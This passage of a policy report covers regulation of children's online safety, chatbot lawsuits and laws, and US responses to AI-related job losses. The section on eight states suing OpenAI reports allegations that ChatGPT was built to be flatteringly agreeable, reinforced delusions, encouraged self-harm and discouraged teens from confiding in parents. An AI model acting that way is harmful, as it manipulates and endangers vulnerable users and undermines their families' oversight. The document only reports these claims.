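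Ofcom, the regulator, then had to write codes of practice. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those protecting children in July 2025. The decision lag was six years from the green paper, and the delivery lag for the duties protecting children was 21 months, so a child who was 13 when the green paper came out was at least 20 when those duties took effect.

Some of the delay improved the law. According to the official notes to the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), a parliamentary committee heard more than 50 witnesses on the draft, and ministers then extended the bill to all providers of online pornography. The final Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Better scrutiny might explain a year or two of the delay, but it is unlikely to explain six years.

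In June 2026, the government went further and announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which it expected to put before Parliament by Christmas and bring into force in spring 2027. The children's duties had been in effect for less than a year, so ministers had had little time to find out what the first law had achieved. Nine in ten parents who responded to the government's consultation were in favour of the ban, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026).

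### Australia's minimum-age law

Australia moved much faster. The government announced in September 2024 that it would legislate, and Parliament passed the law on 29 November, eight days after ministers introduced it. The Senate's inquiry gave the public about one day to comment. From 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalties.

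Platforms removed or restricted around 4.7 million accounts in the first days, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about 2 million people aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or dormant, and the total doesn't mean that nearly every child lost access.

The survey results are far less impressive. eSafety, the Australian regulator, surveyed over 4,000 children and parents before the law took effect and about 1,000 of them again three months afterwards. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of 10-to-15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a reduction of about a fifth, or roughly 200,000 children.

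Few children needed clever tricks to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had an account told eSafety that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. Worryingly, among parents of children who used social media, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23% to 33%.

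A smaller study had even more discouraging results. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over. If the law was working, social media use should have jumped at the 16th birthday. The study found no clear jump, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

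This doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Barnes and colleagues designed their study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 15 points. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14-to-15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which might be an early sign that the law was having some effect.

The group effect that Haidt describes may also be starting, since the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%. If that continues, later surveys may find larger changes than the first did. But researchers can't use Australia to test whether social media harms teenagers until the law substantially reduces teenagers' use of it.

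Australia's government has responded by strengthening enforcement. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a June bill that would raise the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator, eSafety, demand board minutes and internal emails. In October, ministers said they would sue over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat (The News International, 2026, *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*). The law's future was also uncertain, because the country's highest court was hearing challenges to it on 3 November (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia’s highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

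### The Kids Online Safety Act and the Meta settlement

After Haugen's leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps in their design to prevent specific harms to minors. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Opponents feared that companies would protect themselves by removing lawful material, for example on sexuality.

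The House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called the package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the original bill again, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Large majorities favoured some kind of law, but Congress had still not agreed on one four and a half years after the original bill was introduced.

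State governments got further by going to court. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta over harm to children. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The measures bind only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

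### Chatbots: the first deaths and the first laws

A Belgian man's death in early 2023 was the first to attract wide attention. His widow blamed a chatbot on the app Chai. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

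Causation is contested here too, but a chat log lets a court read everything a chatbot wrote to one child. Although the log can't establish whether the child would have lived without the chatbot, most people find it easier to judge than an average across 350,000 teenagers.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Many people have such thoughts without ever using a chatbot, so the figure doesn't show how many cases ChatGPT caused. Governments can still use it to estimate roughly how many people a safety rule might affect.

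New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025, as part of its budget. California's better-known law, SB 243, followed on 13 October and took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies whose chatbots offer companionship must:

- tell users that they are talking to a machine, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service;
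- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them.

People harmed by a violation of California's companion chatbot law can sue. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangers, because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using such products. California acted quickly, but with the milder of the two bills. The law's protections for minors also depend on the company knowing a user's age, which Australia has struggled with under its own law. Companies don't have to start annual reports to the state on crisis referrals until July 2027, so there will be little official data before then.

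Most national rules on children's use of chatbots are still only planned. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to hand over information about their chatbots, and the following month senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. The bills that the Senate committee approved in August 2026 also covered chatbots. Britain intends to set a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots and to restrict similar features for minors on other chatbots.

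OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products before California's law took effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued the company. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. Public pressure and the prospect of new laws probably influenced these changes, as well as lawsuits.

### Eight states against OpenAI

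On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and use it longer, and that the company misled users about the risks. According to the complaints, ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

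The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such a restriction goes well beyond protecting children, and a state judge hearing a consumer-protection case seems a poor choice to decide on it.

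OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also told reporters that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures are reassuring about typical users, but the lawsuits concern unusual ones, and a teenager who talks to ChatGPT for five hours every night hardly affects the average.

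The coalition of states suing OpenAI is much smaller than the one against Meta, and every member except Arizona has a Republican attorney general, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article in the newsletter Platformer, points out. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and there were dozens of private suits.

### Whether governments were faster the second time

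How quickly governments responded depends heavily on the starting date. Britain's Online Safety Act came 17 years after Facebook opened to the public, while California's chatbot law came less than three years after ChatGPT's release. But chatbots also spread much faster than social media, and both laws passed only after the harm had become a public scandal. The table counts from the event or announcement that led to each law.

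| Law | Starting point | Passed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Online Safety Act | Green paper, October 2017 | October 2023 | July 2025 for children's duties |
| Australia, minimum age | Government announcement, September 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 |
| US, Kids Online Safety Act | Facebook leak, September 2021 | Still a bill in August 2026 | – |
| California, design rules for children | Facebook leak, September 2021 | September 2022 | Blocked by a judge in September 2023 |
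| California, companion chatbots | First US lawsuit over a death, October 2024 | October 2025 | January 2026 |

California's decision lag was about a year for both laws. Its 2022 law would have required online services to consider children's interests in their design. A federal judge blocked it before it took effect because it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech, leaving its delivery lag indefinite. The chatbot law took effect on schedule, with a delivery lag of 11 weeks, perhaps because it requires much less.

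Governments learned something from social media. State legislators knew what to ask for, parents' groups already existed, and attorneys general could reuse legal arguments they had tried on Meta. But Congress was no quicker to pass a law about chatbots than about social media.

Courts and states have therefore provided much of the protection that Congress has not, but they are an imperfect substitute. A lawsuit usually starts after someone has been hurt. The states' case against Meta took almost three years to settle, and their cases against OpenAI had just begun. State laws protect people in other states only if companies decide to apply them everywhere, and federal judges can block them. Unlike most legislation, however, lawsuits can force companies to disclose internal research, which is how Meta's abandoned 2020 experiment became public.

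Lawsuits are a much less promising route for displaced workers. Consumer-protection and product-liability laws let a family or a state sue a company for misleading people or selling something dangerous. A bookkeeper replaced by software normally has nobody to sue, because neither the employer nor the company that made the software has broken a law.

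## The American response to AI and jobs, 2025 and 2026

Displaced workers can rarely sue anyone, so they depend on programmes that governments create. By early December 2026 the United States had not created one for people displaced by AI. Congress had passed none of the bills described below, and the White House was relying mostly on existing training money. Three states had gone further by requiring employers to report layoffs, but their rules don't provide any money for workers.

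| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI Action Plan | Directs existing money to AI training and calls for a research hub | Policy since July 2025, partly carried out |
| New York layoff notices | Ask whether automation contributed | In force since March 2025 |
| Connecticut layoff notices | Cover whether AI or other new technology is connected to the layoffs | In force since October 2026 |
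| California's SB 951 | Requires notice of layoffs caused by AI, and quarterly statistics | Signed, starts July 2027 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Requires yearly reports on jobs lost and gained through AI | Passed, with the governor's decision due by the end of the year |
| Six bills reviewed by GovAI | Collect data, support training, create a commission | Proposed |
| Greg Casar's bill | Taxes AI companies to pay for public jobs | Proposed in August 2026 |
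| Mark Kelly's bill | Taxes the industry to pay for training, national service and benefits | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Ron Wyden's bill | Raises and lengthens unemployment benefits | Draft published in October 2026 |

### The White House plan

Donald Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan is based on the view that AI will complement American workers, not replace them. It asked federal agencies to prioritize AI skills in education and training, and asked the Treasury to clarify when employers can pay for AI courses tax-free. It included no new money for people who lose their jobs, but the Labor Department was to use existing funds to retrain people displaced by AI and to help states work out who qualifies. The department was also to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on jobs and plan for different scenarios.

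The Labor Department took some steps quickly because they didn't need a vote in Congress. In August 2025 it encouraged states to spend existing federal training grants on AI skills, and in February 2026 it published a framework for teaching people to use AI.

Progress on the research hub is harder to find. In June 2026 a draft House bill proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub inside the Labor Department, and in July senators were promoting another bill that would require one. The department may have started some of the work, but a year after the plan, no law had established the hub.

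The administration has also proposed making unemployment benefits harder to keep. A rule proposed in August 2026 would require claimants to carry out more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026). This may do little harm where vacancies are plentiful, but a translator in a shrinking market could soon run out of suitable employers to contact and would then have to send applications she knew were pointless.

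The agreement AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 is mainly about safety. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and neither commitment concerns jobs. Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of the AI task force he announced in October, so employment is unlikely to be its priority.

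### The condition of the statistics

Any research hub would depend on federal labour statistics, which have had several recent problems. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), after a weak jobs report. That autumn a 43-day government shutdown stopped the bureau from carrying out its October household survey, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. Fewer than 70% of households now respond to the survey, compared with nearly 90% a decade earlier.

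These problems matter more for measuring AI's effects on jobs than for measuring those of an ordinary recession. Economists can estimate the national unemployment rate even if some people don't answer the survey, but the survey reaches few 22-to-25-year-old programmers. This is partly why economists have turned to private payroll records.

The official surveys also lack the right questions for this purpose. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that worker surveys do not show how AI is changing the tasks within a job. Business surveys include questions about AI, but the government does not routinely link the answers to data on the same firms' hiring and pay.

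Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Jim Banks and Todd Young, both Republicans, have introduced the AI DATA Act to improve federal surveys. In an announcement from Kelly's office, *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, McEntarfer complains that the country spends billions on AI and "virtually nothing on measuring its impact" on workers. Two other former BLS commissioners also support the bill.

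### Six bills on data and training

Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on the labour market. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, reviewed them in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026) and found that their main priorities were better data and support for training.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the bill from Warner and Hawley, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026, according to Giella. The website Built In suggested that Trump might find the bill awkward to block if Congress passed it, because he could appear to be siding with technology companies against workers.

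The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Banks introduced in December 2025, is more ambitious about measurement. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts and require it to set up the research hub. Companies could choose whether to share data on their use of AI, but would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The bill has sponsors from both parties, including the Democrat John Hickenlooper, and a Senate subcommittee discussed it on 29 July, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The PREPARE Act would also commission a study of rapid retraining for displaced workers, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

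The sums for measurement are small. The standards agency NIST would get $7 million over five years for prizes for good tests of which tasks AI can automate, according to Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). That is less than the $10 million Anthropic had committed to its own economic research programme by the autumn of 2025. A second set of prizes would reward accurate short-term forecasts of AI's effects on jobs. This is a clever idea, because if a forecaster correctly predicts next year's hiring of paralegals, Congress has some reason to listen to her about the year after.

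Three of the other bills mainly support training. The Workforce of the Future Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act would do so largely through grants. The AI Workforce Training Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would give employers a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year per employee, equal to 30% of what they spend on AI training. The credit would help people whose employer wants to keep them, and some of it would pay for courses that firms would have bought anyway.

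The Economy of the Future Commission Act would create a commission to study the problem and give it 13 months to produce legislative recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission to Study AI*. If Congress created the commission in early 2027, the recommendations would arrive in early 2028, and Congress would still have to turn them into law. By the time the automation commission of the 1960s reported, falling unemployment had made its work largely moot. A commission on AI could just as easily find that unemployment had risen by the time it reported.

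GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably tell which layoffs AI caused or which workers are likely to lose their jobs next. It also questions whether pilot programs, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrived sooner or were more severe than those of past technologies. It calls the bills first steps and recommends strengthening unemployment insurance and planning for much more drastic change.

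### The House draft on AI

The most detailed federal rules on layoffs appear in a much larger proposal. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), written by a law firm that represents employers, describes how the layoff provisions would work:

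1. An employer with at least 100 staff already has to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act.
2. If AI was a "substantial factor", the notice would have to say so and describe the AI and how the employer uses it.
3. The employer would estimate in good faith what percentage of the job losses AI caused.
4. It would also explain what it had done, if anything, to retrain the workers first.

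The Labor Department would have 300 days to explain what counts as a substantial factor. An employer's percentage would be hard to challenge as long as it was a reasonable estimate.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supported the draft early on, but labour groups and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it. Much of the dispute concerned a different part of the draft, which would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but leave in place state laws on how employers use AI. Fisher Phillips expected no progress on the draft before August and was watching for progress in 2027.

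In July, House members introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for companies that build frontier models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Oversight of AI developers therefore seems to have moved ahead of the provisions for workers.

### Wyden's bill on unemployment benefits

On 23 October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released draft legislation that would give more money directly to people without work than any other proposal. It builds on the 2025 bill that would have reformed the benefit trigger. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, co-sponsors it with Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren.

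The Senate Finance Committee's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would set national minimums for unemployment benefits, where states now decide most of the details. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly payment would be at least 75% of the worker's average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

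In a state where the average wage is $1,200 a week, the maximum benefit under the bill would be at least $800. A receptionist who earned $1,000 a week would receive $750, while a programmer who earned $2,500 might get only $800, or 32% of her former pay. The bill would still improve greatly on most states' present rules, but it would protect lower-paid workers much better than the well-paid office workers whose jobs are often the most exposed to AI.

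*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks where unemployment reached 8.5%. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) says this would double the current length. The 2025 bill would have allowed up to 52 weeks on top of regular benefits, so the new version may be more generous than these reports suggest, or Wyden may have scaled it back. As in the 2025 bill, the federal government would pay the full cost of the extra weeks. The draft also provides a transition for people who are partway through their extra weeks when their state stops qualifying, instead of ending their payments at once.

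Other parts of the bill would apply even if the unemployment rate stayed below 8.5%. A jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). A new Transition Wages programme would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake reports that it could add up to 26 weeks of payments, and also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years.

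Transition Wages is the weaker part of the design because someone has to decide whether technology displaced the worker. Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same problem with imports. The jobseeker's allowance avoids this problem and might also reach young people with little work history.

Wyden announced the bill without an estimate of its cost. As a rough guide to one part, paying a worker $600 a week for 26 weeks of retraining would cost $15,600. For a million workers, the total would be $15.6 billion, many times what the lapsed trade programme spent annually in its last years. Wyden proposes to raise money for workers through a separate tax on companies that operate data centres, and would also end several of their tax breaks. This tax is more practical than one on jobs lost to AI because data centres are easy to find and count, but Congress would have to pass two difficult bills instead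 of one.

The main benefit standards would apply from January 2028, or earlier in states that changed their rules sooner. Republicans control the Finance Committee, so Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to pass without support from both parties.

### Kelly's fund and Casar's tax

Senator Mark Kelly would make the AI industry pay, and his earlier roadmap proposed an AI Horizon Fund with contributions from leading AI companies. The roadmap, described in his office's *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap to Make AI Work*, also mentioned a possible 12 million job transitions by 2030. People can change jobs without a period out of work, so this is not a forecast that 12 million people will need help.

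In September 2026 Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would create the fund with a tax on the industry. The money would go to training, apprenticeships, help for people starting businesses and stronger unemployment benefits. It would also pay for a large expansion of national service, or paid community work. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) that these jobs could give entry-level workers the experience they need. Kelly's office collected the endorsements, so they don't show how likely the bill is to pass. But Sperling has identified a real strength, since few of the other proposals offer people a first job.

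Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill with a more explicit link to unemployment in August 2026. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) and Osmonbekov describe the mechanism:

1. A large AI company calculates 2% of the value of the tokens it sells and 3% of its revenue from AI services, and pays whichever is higher.
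2. Those rates apply when national unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise automatically if it goes higher.
3. The money goes to a new Work Protection Administration, which gives grants to states, cities, unions, charities and colleges.
4. The recipients create jobs in areas such as housebuilding, infrastructure, child care and care for elderly people.

If someone uses a model with downloadable weights, there may be no sale to tax, so the company deploying the model pays instead if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. This closes one loophole, but a company could still avoid the tax by claiming that it uses the model to improve its service.

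Casar's office argues that the tax would help offset the advantage companies gain by automating a job, but at the opening rates it would offset very little. An employer pays payroll taxes of 7.65%, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000. If it replaced that employee with $2,000 of AI services a year, a 3% tax would come to $60. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay 10% on tokens. Even at that rate, the tax would be $200.

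The revenue could still be useful. If the companies covered by the tax had $200 billion of AI revenue a year, 3% would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. A severe shock would require far more jobs, but the tax rate would then be higher. Unlike the Swedish councils' payroll contributions, which shrink as employers cut staff, a tax on AI sales should raise more as firms use more AI, unless prices fall fast enough to offset the growth in use.

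The automatic increase could come late, as with any trigger tied to national unemployment. The grants would also take time to create jobs, because a city has to apply, plan a project and hire people. Casar says the federal government is now "doing nothing to protect workers" from mass unemployment. This overlooks the Labor Department's work on training, but it is fair with respect to new income support.

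Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger tax, a one-time 50% levy on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. This would change who owns the gains from AI, but shares may not be the quickest way to help someone who has just lost their job.

Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but committees have to start over. The data bills have better prospects because they have Republican sponsors and cost little. Wyden, Kelly and Casar would need Republican votes for new taxes or large new spending, and the named sponsors of the Wyden and Casar bills are all Democrats.

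### What New York's employers disclosed

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York told the state's labour department to find out when automation contributes to layoffs. The department added a question about this to its layoff form in March, a combined decision and delivery lag of about two months. Employers must answer the question, and they normally file the form 90 days before the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must also choose the kind of technology involved, such as AI or robots, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025).

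A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices, and none had cited AI or automation (National Law Review, 2026). Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had discussed adopting AI tools, but none selected automation as a reason, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

Their answers may have been accurate. A bank can adopt AI in one department and lay people off in another because business is bad. But employers also have a reason not to check the box. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company sells software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

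### How an employer can comply and reveal little

The rules leave room for an employer to obey the law and disclose almost nothing. In New York, an employer with at least 50 full-time staff generally has to file a notice if it lays off at least 25 of them and they make up a third of the workforce at one site, or if it lays off 250 in total. These thresholds come from SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. An insurer with 900 claims staff at one site who have started using AI could take any of these routes:

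- It lays off 200 people. That is 22% of the site and fewer than 250 people, so the insurer files no notice.
- It stops replacing people who leave. The team might shrink by 300 over a few years without a single layoff.
- It lays off 320 people and gives the reason as a reorganisation. AI may have made the reorganisation possible, but managers can honestly disagree about whether it caused the job losses.
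- It ticks the box and selects AI. The follow-up question asks which technology the insurer used, not how many of the 320 jobs it replaced.

Clearer guidance would help with ambiguous reorganisations, but not with hiring freezes, which are the more serious gap if AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people.

Asking employers for percentages, as the House draft does, would produce more information but wouldn't solve the problem of causation. An employer that estimated AI's share at 5% would be hard to contradict, especially if the law protected any reasonable estimate.

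### Connecticut, California and New York's second law

Connecticut passed a broader AI law in June 2026, and it took effect in October. Giella reports that employers there must now say in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. Companies must also tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring. Governor Ned Lamont said states could "no longer wait for Washington".

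California's SB 951, which Gavin Newsom signed in September, applies from July 2027. Employers will have to tell workers if AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The state will publish a summary of technological displacement every quarter and study AI's effect on hiring. The study may be more useful than the notices because it doesn't have to depend on employers' explanations.

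New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act to try to fill the gap in the state's own notices. The act would cover every business with more than 50 employees that operates in the state, and publicly traded companies of any size, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. These companies would report each year on employees displaced by AI, hours cut or added, new jobs created and positions left unfilled because of AI. The labour department would publish totals by industry, region and size of business, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

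Asking about unfilled positions is an improvement, since a bookkeeping firm that stopped filling five trainee posts would have to report them even if it laid nobody off. The figures would still be the firm's own estimates, and the state would publish only totals, so outsiders could not compare a company's report with what it told its investors.

Employers dislike the bill. In *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, the CHRO Association, a group of senior personnel executives, calls the bill potentially the most expansive disclosure regime of its kind in the country. An opponent quoted by The Post-Journal (2026), a western New York newspaper, asked whether using ChatGPT for an advertisement instead of hiring a marketer would count. He argued that the labour department could run a survey if it wanted to know about AI.

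The question about the advertisement is a good one because a firm often cannot know whom it would have hired without AI. Firms would have the same difficulty answering a survey, and they could ignore the survey. But a survey could ask a sample of firms detailed questions, and the rest would not have to fill in an annual form.

Hochul had until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. She had not taken a public position on it when the National Law Review described her mixed record. She had signed some AI laws after negotiating weaker terms and had vetoed a health privacy bill as unworkable. If she signs, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027, giving New York data on missing jobs about two years after it added the question to its layoff notices.

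Palagashvili has suggested that employers, who already report each worker's wages to the states for unemployment insurance, also report the worker's occupation. They would not have to say anything about AI. Officials could then see within months that a state had lost, for example, a tenth of its junior accounting jobs. They would not know the cause, but they would know where people needed help. This seems a better basis for policy than a box that no employer ticks, although the extra data might strain some states' old computer systems.

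### The economists' letter

The economists' July 2026 statement drew support from people who disagree on many other issues. *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its organisers included Anton Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI the year before. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke signed the statement, as did OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

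The signatures are evidence that concern about AI and jobs has become respectable among leading economists. Economists were slow to recognise the China shock, but many have spoken up about AI before large job losses appear in the data. The support of AI executives is harder to interpret, since their companies benefit when people believe AI is about to transform the economy.

The statement's weakness is that it proposes no specific legislation and names no occupations or dates. That probably helped it attract so many signatures. It also lets a senator who wants a commission and one who wants a 50% tax both claim to be doing what the economists asked.

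### A window of 12 to 24 months

A private task force offered more detail in December. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, ran it with Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. The task force's report made 19 recommendations and urged governments, employers, unions and others to design or carry them out within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

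The recommendations include a data partnership run by the BLS, paid residencies for people starting their careers, changes to unemployment insurance, and adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI. They also include savings accounts for learning and help with moving house. An AI Prosperity Fund would pay for some of this with redirected training money, revenue from the AI sector or other taxes, but the task force did not specify an amount.

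A window that opened in December 2026 would close between December 2027 and December 2028. Past laws suggest that a response within that window is possible, but the timing would be tight. Kennedy's training law may have taken about two years to go from proposal to first trainees. If Congress passed Wyden's benefit standards during 2027, they would meet or miss the earlier deadline by a few weeks. A new programme of adjustment assistance would be harder to deliver in time, because it would need the same proof of cause as Transition Wages.

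The task force's wording is also lenient, because a government that had designed a programme by the end of 2028 but paid nobody could claim to have met the deadline.

### The case for waiting or taking smaller steps

The task force found no mass unemployment caused by AI, and mixed evidence on hiring. Federal Reserve researchers it cited estimated that AI helped in 6.3% of work hours, and an August 2026 update put the share at 5.3%. If those figures are right, most work still does not involve AI, and Congress may have time to learn more before it commits large sums.

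At the July hearing, Palagashvili raised the familiar doubts about how much AI explains the slowdown in hiring young people. She wanted measurement that would be useful in several possible futures, instead of policies built around one. That is sensible advice about data, but it is less persuasive as a reason to leave unemployment insurance alone, because better insurance would also be useful in several futures, including an ordinary recession.

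Will Rinehart gave a congressional committee a different reason for caution. He accepts that employment has fallen among young people in occupations exposed to AI, but thinks friction in hiring is a likely explanation. AI has changed how people search for jobs, and employers may find it harder to identify good candidates who have little experience. If he is right, longer benefits would not address the cause, and paid trials or trusted qualifications would help more. AI would still be partly responsible, but because applicants and recruiters use it, not because it replaces workers.

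Others at the hearing wanted action on careers more than on unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organisation in Indianapolis, thought the greatest long-term risk was that AI would disrupt the ways people gain experience. Justin Heck, of the group Opportunity@Work, warned that a company which automates the demanding parts of junior jobs may also lose its future managers. Apprenticeships and paid residencies would address these risks better than bigger benefits would. Employers have a reason to help pay for this training, but each may hope that its competitors will provide it instead.

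GovAI describes a trade-off between the risk of wasting money on an exaggerated threat and the risk of leaving workers without support. The size of each risk depends on the policy. A retraining programme for displaced paralegals or a new agency to create public jobs could waste most of its budget if the predicted job losses never came. Benefits that last longer only when unemployment rises would cost little in that case. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* similarly argues for stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason, which would be worthwhile even if AI displaced very few of them.

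Equitable Growth adds that widespread job loss would require more than unemployment insurance, but people would still need an income while Congress debated other measures.

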